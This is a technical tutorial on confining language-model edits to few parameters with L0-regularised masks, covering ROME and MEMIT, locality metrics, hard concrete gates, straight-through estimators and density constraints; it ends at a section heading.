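# Sparse, L0-regularised masks for confining model edits to a few parameters

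## What a model edit is and where a mask enters

A model edit is a deliberate change to a trained neural network, meant to alter its behaviour on chosen inputs and leave it unchanged on all others. Most edits target language models, because their parameters store facts, some of which are wrong or go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a handful of them is too expensive. The editor is the procedure that computes the change. A mask is a set of values, one for each weight or group of weights, that end as zeros and ones and mark which weights the edit selects. An L0 penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the number of ones, which encourages the editor to select few weights. Confining an edit to few weights is meant to limit its effect on other behaviour, but it does not guarantee this.

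### A wrong capital

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another, to answer questions from memory. When asked "What is the capital of Namibia?", its top answer was "Namibia" instead of the correct answer, Windhoek.

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the corrected example. A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, most of them arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model gives "Windhoek" a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that weight. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

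$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The step repeats until the model gives the right answer.

This rule does not preserve the model's other answers, such as its answer about the capital of France. The loss covers one question, but its gradient is non-zero for almost every weight, so almost every weight changes, and the other answers depend on the same weights. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty to the way a model stores each fact across many weights and uses each weight for many facts. When they fine-tuned on a set of changed facts with no constraint, accuracy on the unchanged facts fell almost to zero.

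Fine-tuning a model to change one answer can also change many of its other answers. De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of their question-answering model on a single new answer, stopping as soon as the output changed. The new answers were the model's own lower-ranked candidates, so not all of them were corrections. The edited model kept only 67.55% of its other answers, compared with 91.43% when only the first layer was allowed to change. On a true-or-false fact-checking task, the model kept 86.95% when all layers could change and 99.44% when only the first could. These figures are higher because the probability of a yes-or-no output can shift a good deal without crossing the threshold.

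So restricting the change helped, but on fact-checking it also made the edit apply to fewer paraphrases of the edited claim. The model with one edited layer gave the new verdict for only 42% of them, compared with 96% when all layers could change.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

That trade is the reason editors answer to three criteria, which *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) sets out in the form most later work uses. Write $f_0$ for the original model, $f_e$ for the edited one, $(x_e, y_e)$ for the edited input and its new output, and $N(x_e)$ for the inputs that mean the same as $x_e$. In notation close to that of Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*:

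- Reliability: $f_e(x_e) = y_e$. The edit took.
- Generalisation: $f_e(x) = y_e$ for every $x$ in $N(x_e)$. It holds under rewording.
- Locality: $f_e(x) = f_0(x)$ for every $x$ outside $N(x_e)$. Everything else stays as it was.

Papers also call these efficacy, paraphrase accuracy and specificity. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) illustrate them in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The model should output "baseball" for the sentence used in the edit and for "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", but not for Kobe Bryant.

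An editor that does nothing has perfect locality, so locality is easy to achieve alone. When Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, an older editor called MEND scored 83.0 on specificity and 15.7 on efficacy. The unedited model scored 83.5 and 15.2, so MEND had left it almost unchanged. Researchers therefore often combine the three scores in a harmonic or geometric mean, which one very low score pulls down.

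Measuring locality takes two decisions, one of which is what to compare the edited model's output with. *HoReN* (2026) checks whether its output tokens match the original model's, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as preserved. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, compares the full probability distributions before and after the edit. This test is stricter because it also detects changes in probability that leave the top answer the same.

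The other decision is which inputs to check. Testing every input is impossible, so researchers use a sample of control inputs, on which the model should behave as before. The choice of sample matters a great deal, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tested fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). On zsRE, a question-answering dataset whose control questions are random unrelated facts, specificity fell only from 24.2 to 23.2. They then built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert, with control prompts about neighbouring subjects. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the control prompts are about places such as the Louvre. The neighbourhood score is the share of those prompts on which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. Fine-tuning lowered this score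 from 78.1 to 40.4.

CounterFact remains a hard test. *KLOD* (2026) tested two recent fine-tuning editors, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, on it and found high reliability and generalisation but a collapse in locality.

### Locality and localised updates

The fine-tuning that did this damage changed one weight matrix in one layer, which has about 10 million weights, under 1% of GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had searched for the layer where fine-tuning worked best. On GPT-J, the same method lowered the neighbourhood score from 83.0 to 10.3.

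A localised update changes only a small part of the weights, whereas locality concerns the model's outputs. ROME, the editor Meng and colleagues propose, also rewrites a single matrix of the same shape in GPT-2 XL, and the neighbourhood score after its edits was 75.4. The two updates are equally localised by weight count, but their locality differs by 35 points.

Keeping the weight change small is no safer. De Cao and colleagues trained two versions of a hypernetwork, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. The first had to keep the weight change small, and it preserved 46.66% of the other answers in question answering, fewer than plain fine-tuning. The second had to keep the model's *outputs* on control inputs close to the original, with no limit on how many weights changed or by how much, and it preserved 98.73%. Its updates were still concentrated in a few components,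 although the training did not require this.

In one case, a wide update preserved more of a model's other answers than a narrow one. De Cao and colleagues also tested Zhu and colleagues' method, which caps how far any single weight may move. It preserved 95.56% of other answers when applied to all layers and 92.86% when applied to the first layer alone, with a success rate near 81% in both cases. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if changing fewer weights always made an edit more local.

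### ROME and MEMIT: confined but not sparse

ROME and its successor MEMIT are the baselines in most later work, and both rely on the structure of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Apart from a normalisation step, the MLP computes $W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$, where $W_{fc}$ widens the vector, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $W_{proj}$ narrows the vector again.

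Meng and colleagues treat $W_{proj}$, written $W$ from here on, as a lookup table. The vector $k$ that enters it is a key, which encodes a subject such as the Space Needle, and the product $Wk$ is the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the subject's key over several short texts to get $k_*$. It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that would make the model output "Paris". Last, it changes $W$ so that $k_*$ maps exactly to $v_*$, with the least squared error on the other keys:

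$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys are common. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME imposes a new fact as an equality, while MEMIT fits many new facts at once by least squares, with a closed-form solution for the whole batch. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an efficacy of 98.9 and a neighbourhood score of 73.7, while ROME, applied to one fact after another, had fallen to about 50 on both. Both methods edit layers chosen by tracing where the model recalls facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that such tracing does not predict where an edit works best.

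ROME's update is confined to one matrix, and it is tempting to call it sparse. It isn't. The update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. The column (1, 2) times the row (3, 5, 4) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&5&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&5&4\\6&10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

so five numbers fill six cells, and none of the cells is zero. In GPT-2 XL the edited matrix is 1,600 by 6,400. A column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400 describe the whole update, 8,000 in all, and together they alter about 10 million weights. A sparse change works the other way round. It might alter 1,600 weights, one in each row and no two in the same column, and leave the other 10 million exactly as they were, and its rank would then be 1,600, the highest possible for a matrix of that shape.

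The formula also shows how an update that changes every weight in the matrix can leave other facts intact. For any other key $k$, the update adds $\Lambda$ times the scalar $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$ to the output, so the output barely changes when that scalar is close to zero.

### Three norms

"Small change" can mean few weights or short steps, and three measures keep these apart. Take a change to three weights, $(0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4)$.

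- The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up their absolute sizes: 0.7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares: 0.5.

Halving the change halves its L1 and L2 norms but leaves its L0 norm at 2. A true norm must scale with its vector, so the L0 norm is not strictly a norm, and *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduces it as a "norm" in quotation marks.

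An L1 or L2 training penalty falls as any entry shrinks, so it pulls down large, useful entries along with the rest. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, stress that L0 has no such effect, because it penalises every non-zero entry equally, whatever its size. An L0 penalty therefore leaves room for a few big changes that would exceed an L2 limit. But an L2 limit leaves room for small changes to many weights, which an L0 limit would rule out. Moving 10 million weights by 0.001 each gives an L2 norm of about 3.2, the same as moving one weight by 3.2. Zhu and colleagues' method limits the L2 norm or the largest single entry, so every weight is still free to move.

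L0 is a count, so it has no useful gradient and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Louizos and colleagues worked around this with random gates drawn from what they call the hard concrete distribution.

### What the mask multiplies

Let $m$ be a mask of zeros and ones, and let $\odot$ denote entry-by-entry multiplication. Editing methods multiply one of three things by $m$.

It can multiply the change:

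$$\theta_{new} = \theta + m \odot \delta$$

Where $m$ is 0, the weight keeps its old value. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) learn $\delta$ and $m$ together, with an L0 penalty on their product. Their best version matched the average score of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while changing 0.5% of BERT-large's weights. They wanted to store many task-specific versions of one model in little space, so the result is evidence that new behaviour can need very few changed weights, but it doesn't show whether old behaviour survives.

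The mask can instead multiply the gradient during fine-tuning:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

Here the editor chooses the mask first, then fine-tunes only the selected weights as usual. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) uses a hypernetwork to generate a binary mask for each error of an image classifier, and compares these masks with random masks that select the same number of weights. This random-mask control separates the benefit of changing few weights from the benefit of choosing the right ones.

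With a fixed mask and plain gradient descent, these two uses are equivalent because a sum of masked steps is a masked change. They differ when the mask is still being learned, since the mask then needs its own training signal. Weight decay can also make them differ, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the gradient. The mask must therefore apply to the whole step, including the decay, to keep the other weights unchanged.

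Or the mask can multiply the weights themselves:

$$\theta_{new} = m \odot \theta$$

If the mask multiplies the weights instead of the change, a 0 in the mask sets that weight to zero. For example, with weights $\theta = (2, -1, 5)$, change $\delta = (0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.4)$ and mask $m = (1, 0, 1)$, masking the change gives $\theta + m \odot \delta = (2.3,\ -1,\ 4.6)$, which leaves the middle weight as it was. Masking the weights gives $m \odot \theta = (2, 0, 5)$.

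The first two uses make an edit. Masking the weights supplies no new values, and researchers use it to find what a behaviour depends on or to remove something. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, use it to undo edits. They trained one mask over the matrices that ROME had edited in GPT-2 XL, and deleting 10% of the entries made the model prefer the original fact again for 82% of edits outside the training set. Deleting an entry removes its original weight along with the change made by the edit.

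Percentages like these are easy to misread. Guo and colleagues' "sparsity rate" of 0.5% is the share of weights that change, whereas the "sparsity level" of 0.95 in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* is the share that the mask leaves out. Reporting density, the share of weights a mask selects, avoids this confusion as long as the set of weights is also named. For example, the 10% that Holmov and colleagues delete is 10% of one matrix, or about 0.07% of GPT-2 XL.

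## How an L0 penalty is made trainable

The obvious way to train a sparse edit is to take the loss on the edit and add a fixed price $\lambda$ for every weight that the mask selects:

$$L(\theta + m\odot\delta) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_0$$

Gradient descent cannot minimise an L0 penalty directly. Every trainable version replaces part of the penalty with a smoother approximation, and each approximation introduces its own error.

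### Why counting gives no gradient

An entry of 0.3 in a change adds 1 to the L0 count, and it still adds 1 if it shrinks to 0.2 or 0.0001. The count falls only when the entry reaches exactly zero, and it falls abruptly, so its slope is zero everywhere except at that point, where the slope is undefined. A gradient step on the penalty therefore leaves the entry unchanged, however large $\lambda$ is.

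There are too many possible masks to try them all. A set of $n$ weights has $2^n$ masks, and for the 10 million weights of the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, that number has about 3 million digits. Fixing the size of the edit in advance barely helps, because there are still roughly $10^{543}$ ways to pick 100 weights from that matrix. Jia and Rinard (2023) point out in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* that the search for the best binary mask can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The search is therefore NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

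### From a count to a probability

Louizos and colleagues get around the flat count by making the mask random. Suppose that gate $j$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the $\pi_j$, which has a perfectly good slope, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + m\odot\delta)\big] + \lambda\sum_j \pi_j$$

(In their paper the gates multiply the weights of a network trained from scratch, but the same mathematics applies to a change.)

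The second term is now easy to differentiate, but the first is still hard because the gates in any single draw are zeros and ones, and a slight increase in $\pi_j$ usually leaves them unchanged. REINFORCE, a general-purpose method, can estimate the gradient from the losses of random draws, but the estimates vary widely from draw to draw. Reducing that variance requires auxiliary models or several runs of the network per step.

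Louizos and colleagues instead compute each gate as a continuous function of a trainable number and noise that does not depend on that number. With the noise held fixed, a small change in the trainable number slightly changes the gate, and ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient. The function must also be able to output exactly zero, since a gate of 0.001 still changes its weight.

### The hard concrete gate, step by step

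Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. At every training step, four operations produce the gate $z$:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \text{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is a "binary concrete" sample, and it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how tightly the samples crowd towards the two ends.
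3. Stretch the sample to $\bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, with $\gamma$ a little below 0 and $\zeta$ a little above 1.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1: $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$.

Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, so the stretch is $\bar s = 1.2s - 0.1$. Here are four draws of $u$ for a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$, and in the last column the gate that the same draws give at $\log\alpha = -3$:

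| $u$ | $s$ | $\bar s$ | Gate at $\log\alpha = 0$ | Gate at $\log\alpha = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 | 0.177 |

Together, the stretch and the clip allow gates to be exactly 0 or 1. Without them, every gate would stay strictly between 0 and 1, and no weight would drop out of the edit.

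The penalty needs the probability that a gate is non-zero. Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, a method for compressing language models, spell out the derivation with these same constants. The gate is non-zero when $1.2s - 0.1 > 0$, which means $s > 1/12$. A sigmoid passes 1/12 when its input passes $-\log 11$, about −2.398. So the gate is non-zero when

$$\log u - \log(1-u) \;>\; -\tfrac{2}{3}\log 11 - \log\alpha \;\approx\; -1.60 - \log\alpha$$

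The left side is pure noise, and it follows the logistic distribution, which exceeds any number $a$ with probability $\text{sigmoid}(-a)$. Therefore

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.60)$$

or, for any constants, $\text{sigmoid}\big(\log\alpha - \beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)\big)$. This gives 0.83 at $\log\alpha = 0$, 0.20 at −3 and 0.03 at −5. A mask with one gate at each of these values has an expected count of 1.06, so its penalty is $1.06\lambda$. The formula is exact and smooth, and it needs no sampling.

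The loss does need sampling. Louizos and colleagues draw one set of gates for each batch of training examples, which keeps training fast but makes the gradient noisier. The loss has a nonzero slope with respect to $\log\alpha$ only on draws where the gate lands strictly between 0 and 1, without being clipped. A gate at $\log\alpha = -5$ opens on only 3% of draws, but if its weight is useful, the loss can use those draws to push $\log\alpha$ back up. Without sampling, the same gate would stay at zero and get no gradient from the loss.

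Many gates are partly open during training. At $\log\alpha = 0$, a gate is exactly 0 on 17% of draws, exactly 1 on 17%, and fractional on the rest. The penalty is the same for a gate of 0.02 as for a gate of 1, as it should be for an L0 penalty.

### From random gates to a fixed mask

An edited model needs one definite set of weights, so the noise has to go after training. Louizos and colleagues then compute each gate as

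$$\hat z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha) - 0.1)\big)$$

This is exactly 0 when $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.40, exactly 1 above 2.40, and a fraction in between. At $\log\alpha = 0$ it is 0.5, which would apply the change to that weight at half strength.

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* points out that this value is neither the mean nor the median of the random gate. The median has the same form but with $\log\alpha$ divided by $\beta$, and it reaches zero at $\log\alpha = -1.60$, where the gate is closed on half of all draws. At $\log\alpha = -2$, the median is therefore 0, while the value above is 0.04. In that paper's preliminary experiments the choice made no significant difference, presumably because most trained gates ended far from the border between open and closed.

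When they do not, the fixed mask can differ badly from the one used in training. Suppose 1,000 gates all end at $\log\alpha = -3$. About 200 of them open at each training step, which may well be enough for the edit to succeed, but the fixed mask closes all 1,000 and removes the edit. If all of them end at 0 instead, the expected number of open gates in training is 832, but the fixed mask selects every weight.

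This has happened in practice. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In hundreds of runs, they got either full accuracy with no sparsity or a sparse network that did no better than random guessing. On a smaller image task, the expected sparsity appeared during training, but the final network had none. The method did work on a translation Transformer, where it was among the best they tested at low to moderate sparsity. At high sparsity it did worse than magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and trained 1.24 times as fast.

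The failure on image networks was largely due to training settings. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* reports that in a wide residual network the gates hardly moved from their starting values at the usual learning rate of 0.1. Raising the rate to 6 for the gates alone let them separate towards 0 and 1, with no loss of accuracy. The paper also found a problem with weight decay. The decay term multiplied each squared weight by the probability that its gate was open, so closing gates was an easy way to reduce the term. With a target density of 70%, about 60% of the gates in the layer examined closed instead of 30%. Blocking the decay term's gradient from reaching the gates fixed this.

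Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, blame the noise itself. When they used masks to remove 20% of the attention heads and MLP channels of LLaMA-7B, average benchmark accuracy was 59.95 with hard concrete gates and 61.74 with a version without noise. But the version without noise also had an extra term pushing gates towards 0 or 1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. On a second model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, the gain was only 0.07 points. Allowing gates above 1 helped more than these changes on both models.

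For edits, success, locality and density all need to be measured on the model with the fixed mask, because measurements from the training run are of a different model.

### The straight-through estimator

A simpler approach keeps the mask binary throughout and uses a substitute gradient to train it. Each weight gets a hidden real number, and its mask entry is 1 if that number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model uses the binary mask in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the threshold as the identity function, so the gradient for the mask entry goes "straight through" to the hidden number. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It also says that the estimator is clearly biased, and that its sign is right for a single layer but not guaranteed to be right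 when the gradient passes through more layers.

For a masked change, the straight-through gradient for mask entry $j$ is $g_j\delta_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $j$. This is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the entry went from 0 to 1. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proves more generally that, for random discrete choices, the straight-through gradient equals on average a first-order approximation of the true gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) restates the result.

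Straight-line predictions fail when the loss curves. Suppose the layers above a gate make the loss $(1-3m)^2$. With the gate closed ($m=0$), the loss is 1 and its slope is −6, so the estimator pushes the gate open. With the gate open ($m=1$), the loss is 4 and its slope is +12, so the estimator pushes the gate shut. The gate should stay closed because the loss is lower there, but training may flip it back and forth. A smaller $\delta_j$ makes the loss between the two settings closer to a straight line, so the estimator should be more reliable for masks over small changes than for masks that delete whole weights.

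There is some evidence of unproductive mask flipping in language models. *CAST* (2025) tracked mask updates in SR-STE, a straight-through variant, and found that most occurred among weights near zero, where the choice matters least. The paper attributes this mainly to SR-STE's weight decay, which suppresses large masked weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of the straight-through estimator.

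BinMask, Jia and Rinard's method, is the simplest use of the estimator for an L0 penalty. The hidden numbers start at 0.3 and are clipped between −1 and 1 during training, and an entry is selected while its number is at least 0. The masks stay frozen for the first tenth of training, then train together with the weights. A deselected weight keeps its old value, apart from weight decay, in case it is selected again.

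On small image classifiers, BinMask removed up to 97% of the weights with no statistically significant loss of accuracy, and it slowed training by only 3% to 11%. ProbMask, which uses random masks, lost a lot of accuracy until an extra fine-tuning stage repaired the network. Much of that loss came from batch normalisation, which stores running averages that resampled masks make inaccurate. Standard language models don't use batch normalisation, so BinMask's advantage may not carry over to them.

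A more general advantage of BinMask is that its masks usually settle. Jia and Rinard also used it to choose input features, and counted a mask as settled if at most a fifth of its smoothed values lay between 0.15 and 0.85. By that measure, 75% of BinMask's masks settled, compared with 9% for a competing method with random gates.

### Soft gates with an L1 cost

Another common design uses a sigmoid to give each gate a value between 0 and 1 and penalises the sum or average of those values, which is an L1 penalty. *LayerRoute* (2026), which lets a language model skip some of its layers depending on the input, works this way. It runs a layer if the layer's sigmoid value exceeds 0.5, trains with a straight-through gradient, and penalises the average sigmoid value.

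A penalty on the sum of the gate values can fall while the number of running layers stays the same. Moving a gate from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, lowers the penalty although the layer still runs. Equal sums can also keep different numbers of layers running. Two gates at 0.6 add up to 1.2 and keep both layers, while gates at 0.95 and 0.25 also add up to 1.2 but keep only one.

The bias is worse if the forward pass uses the soft values directly. A gate of 0.1 on a change of $10\delta$ has the same effect as a gate of 1 on a change of $\delta$, but incurs a tenth of the penalty. Unless something limits the size of $\delta$, training can cut the penalty by 90% without removing any weights from the edit. LayerRoute avoids this by thresholding its gates in the forward pass. The hard concrete penalty also avoids it, because it penalises gates for being non-zero, and rescaling $\delta$ cannot compensate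 for a gate that is exactly zero.

An L1 penalty on the weights themselves has the opposite problem, because it shrinks the weights that survive. Jia and Rinard compared it with BinMask on predicting pancreatic cancer from health records. At their best settings, the two scored almost the same on test data (0.836 for L1 and 0.834 for BinMask, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). BinMask used 1.8% of the weights, compared with 7.1% for L1, and its surviving weights were on average more than ten times larger.

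### A limit on density instead of a price

An L0 penalty controls density only indirectly, through its weight $\lambda$, and the density can change abruptly as $\lambda$ varies. When *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* varied $\lambda$ on the image classifier ResNet18, the density of its gates stayed above 80% over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, then dropped suddenly below 40%. Even on a small network, a systematic search for the $\lambda$ that gives a density of 50% took at least six complete training runs.

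The paper's alternative is to set the density and let $\lambda$ adjust itself. Training minimises the loss subject to the condition that the expected density is at most $\varepsilon$. The price starts at zero, and after each step it changes in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{density} - \varepsilon)\big)$$

While the mask is denser than the target, the penalty coefficient keeps rising and more gates close. The method resets the coefficient to zero once the mask meets the target, because the accumulated value would otherwise keep closing gates. The method reliably came within about 1 percentage point of the requested density.

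Recent work on language models adapts this idea. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) trains hard concrete masks towards a target sparsity that rises from zero, usually over more than half of training. Irureta and colleagues use masks to choose which experts to keep in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer holds many alternative sub-networks and uses a few per token. They add a second stage of training because an expected count of $B$ does not guarantee a final count of $B$. In the first stage, the gates are soft and a budget limits the expected number of open gates. In the second, the mask keeps exactly the $B$ experts whose gates are most likely to be open, and a straight-through gradient allows the selection to keep changing.

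They also tested training without the soft budget. Virtually all gates then stayed open until the second stage, which closed the surplus at once. In OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the soft budget lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 45.3% when half of the experts were removed, but raised it from 57.1% to 59.0% when only a quarter were removed. They suggest that for light pruning, the importance scores that set the initial gates were already good enough.

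A density limit also introduces a bias, because somebody has to choose the number. An edit that needs 50 weights would get the same limit as one that needs 5,000. Under an upper limit, nothing rewards an edit for using fewer weights than it is allowed, and some methods, including those of Irureta and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, penalise a count below the target as well as one above it. Huang and colleagues also found that setting the same density for every layer, instead of one density for the whole model, lowered accuracy by about half a point on LLaMA-7B and a full point on DeepSeekMoE-16B.

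### What papers mean by "L0"

For a vector of zeros and ones, the number of nonzero entries, the sum and the sum of squares are equal. For the mask $(1, 0, 1)$, all three are 2. An author can therefore write $\lVert m\rVert_0$ in the objective and compute either of the other two in the code without changing its value. But the gradients differ, because they depend on how each formula behaves between 0 and 1, where the mask values lie during training.

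The BinMask paper's title refers to L0 regularisation, its formula contains $\lVert b\rVert_1$ for a binary mask $b$, and its code uses $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert b\rVert_2^2$. A literal count of the selected weights would provide no gradient for training. The squared penalty has gradient $\lambda b$, which is $\lambda$ for selected weights and 0 for the others. Using $\lVert b\rVert_1$ would give an equally large gradient for selected weights, but its gradient is undefined at 0, so Jia and Rinard use the square instead.

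Huang and colleagues also state an L0 objective, but they train with a ramp-shaped penalty. The penalty on a gate is 0 when the gate's value is 0, rises to 1 at a value of $2\mu$, and stays there. At the start $\mu$ is 0.5, so the penalty on any gate below 1 depends on its size, much as under L1. During training $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, and the ramp steepens until the total penalty is close to a true count of nonzero gates. Even Louizos and colleagues minimise the expected count for a randomly masked network, and Gale and colleagues found that this can differ a good deal from the count in the final network.

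"L0" in a paper usually refers to the goal, so to know what a method optimised, a reader has to check which quantity it differentiates and how it turns the trained gates into a final mask.

### Penalty strength and starting values

The effect of a given coefficient $\lambda$ depends on what the rest of the formula divides by. Louizos and colleagues divide $\lambda$ by the number of training examples, which for a single edit could be one. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* instead divides the count by the number of parameters, so $\lambda$ multiplies a density between 0 and 1. Without any division, even a tiny coefficient can produce a large penalty. Guo and colleagues used $1.25\times10^{-7}$ per weight in diff pruning, which comes to about 42 over the 340 million weights of BERT-large when every gate is open. A coin-flip guess between two answers has a loss of only 0.69.

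Gates usually start open, so that training can identify useful weights before the penalty closes their gates. A gate that starts too far open may hardly move in a short run, because the penalty's slope is small there. For the hard concrete penalty, the slope with respect to $\log\alpha$ is $\lambda P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the gate is non-zero. It falls from $0.14\lambda$ at $\log\alpha = 0$ to $0.0014\lambda$ at $\log\alpha = 5$.

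Jia and Rinard found a related problem on small datasets. The network fitted its training data before BinMask had dropped any features, and after that the loss gave little information about which features mattered. They lowered the starting value from 0.3 to 0.02 so that masks could flip earlier. This problem is likely to affect model edits more than most tasks, because fine-tuning can fit a single corrected fact in a few steps.

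Gates also tend to need their own learning rate. *BFHD* (2026), which uses hard concrete gates in a model of clinical assessments, reports that one shared rate made the gates unstable or damaged the rest of the network. Its constants also differ from those of Louizos and colleagues, with a temperature of 1/8 and a stretch from −1 to 2. A gate at $\log\alpha = -1$ is non-zero with probability 0.29 under these constants, compared with 0.65 under those of Louizos and colleagues. Values of $\log\alpha$ are therefore not comparable between papers that use different constants.

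### One gate per weight, neuron or layer

A gate for every weight doubles the number of trainable parameters. Training with the Adam optimiser stores four numbers for each parameter (its value, its gradient and two running averages), or 16 bytes at standard precision. The gates would take about 164 megabytes of memory for the single GPT-2 XL matrix that ROME edits, and 112 gigabytes for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, not counting the model itself.

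Finished masks are smaller but can still take up a lot of memory. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) stored one byte per entry, or 6.5 gigabytes per mask on an 8-billion-parameter model, and ran out of memory when several masks were in use. Packing eight entries into each byte would reduce this to 0.8 gigabytes per mask. For a very sparse mask, a list of the selected positions would be even smaller.

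Gates need very little extra memory when many weights share each one. Huang and colleagues used one gate per attention head or MLP channel, 350,000 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and training took 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 83 for full fine-tuning. Most of that saving comes from freezing the weights, since LoRA, a method that trains 20 million added parameters and also freezes the original ones, needed 18 gigabytes as well. Irureta and colleagues used coarser gates and trained at most 41,000 numbers for models of up to 30 billion parameters.

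The drawback of coarse gates is lower precision. With one gate per MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, each gate selects 1,600 weights of the matrix $W$, so an edit that needs only one of them must allow all 1,600 to change. Gale and colleagues expected masks over single weights to set an upper limit on how well coarser masks perform at a given density.

Grouping also affects which gates the penalty tends to close. Louizos and colleagues multiply each gate's penalty by the number of weights it covers, so an open gate over a small group adds little to the total. In a small digit classifier with layers of 784, 300 and 100 units, a single $\lambda$ cut the first two layers to 219 and 214 units but left all 100 in the third, where each gate covers only 10 weights. Using a separate $\lambda$ for each layer left 266, 88 and 33 units, and the error rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

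Densities also become harder to interpret. If 80% of the gates on one layer's outputs are open and 70% of the gates on the next layer's outputs are open, the second layer keeps only 56% of its weights, because a weight is kept only when the gates on its input and its output are both open. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* calls this double sparsification.

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) places gates on the input, hidden and output dimensions of a fine-tuning change and proves that this is equivalent to a structured mask over the weights. For a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix, one gate per row and one per column makes 8,000 gates, compared with about 10 million for one gate per weight. However, these gates can only select every weight where a chosen set of rows crosses a chosen set of columns. To change three weights in three different rows and three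 different columns, the mask has to open all nine crossings.

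## Why changing few weights can spare other inputs, and when it does not

An L0 penalty limits how many weights an edit changes. Whether this protects the model's other answers depends on which weights change and by how much.

### The first-order argument

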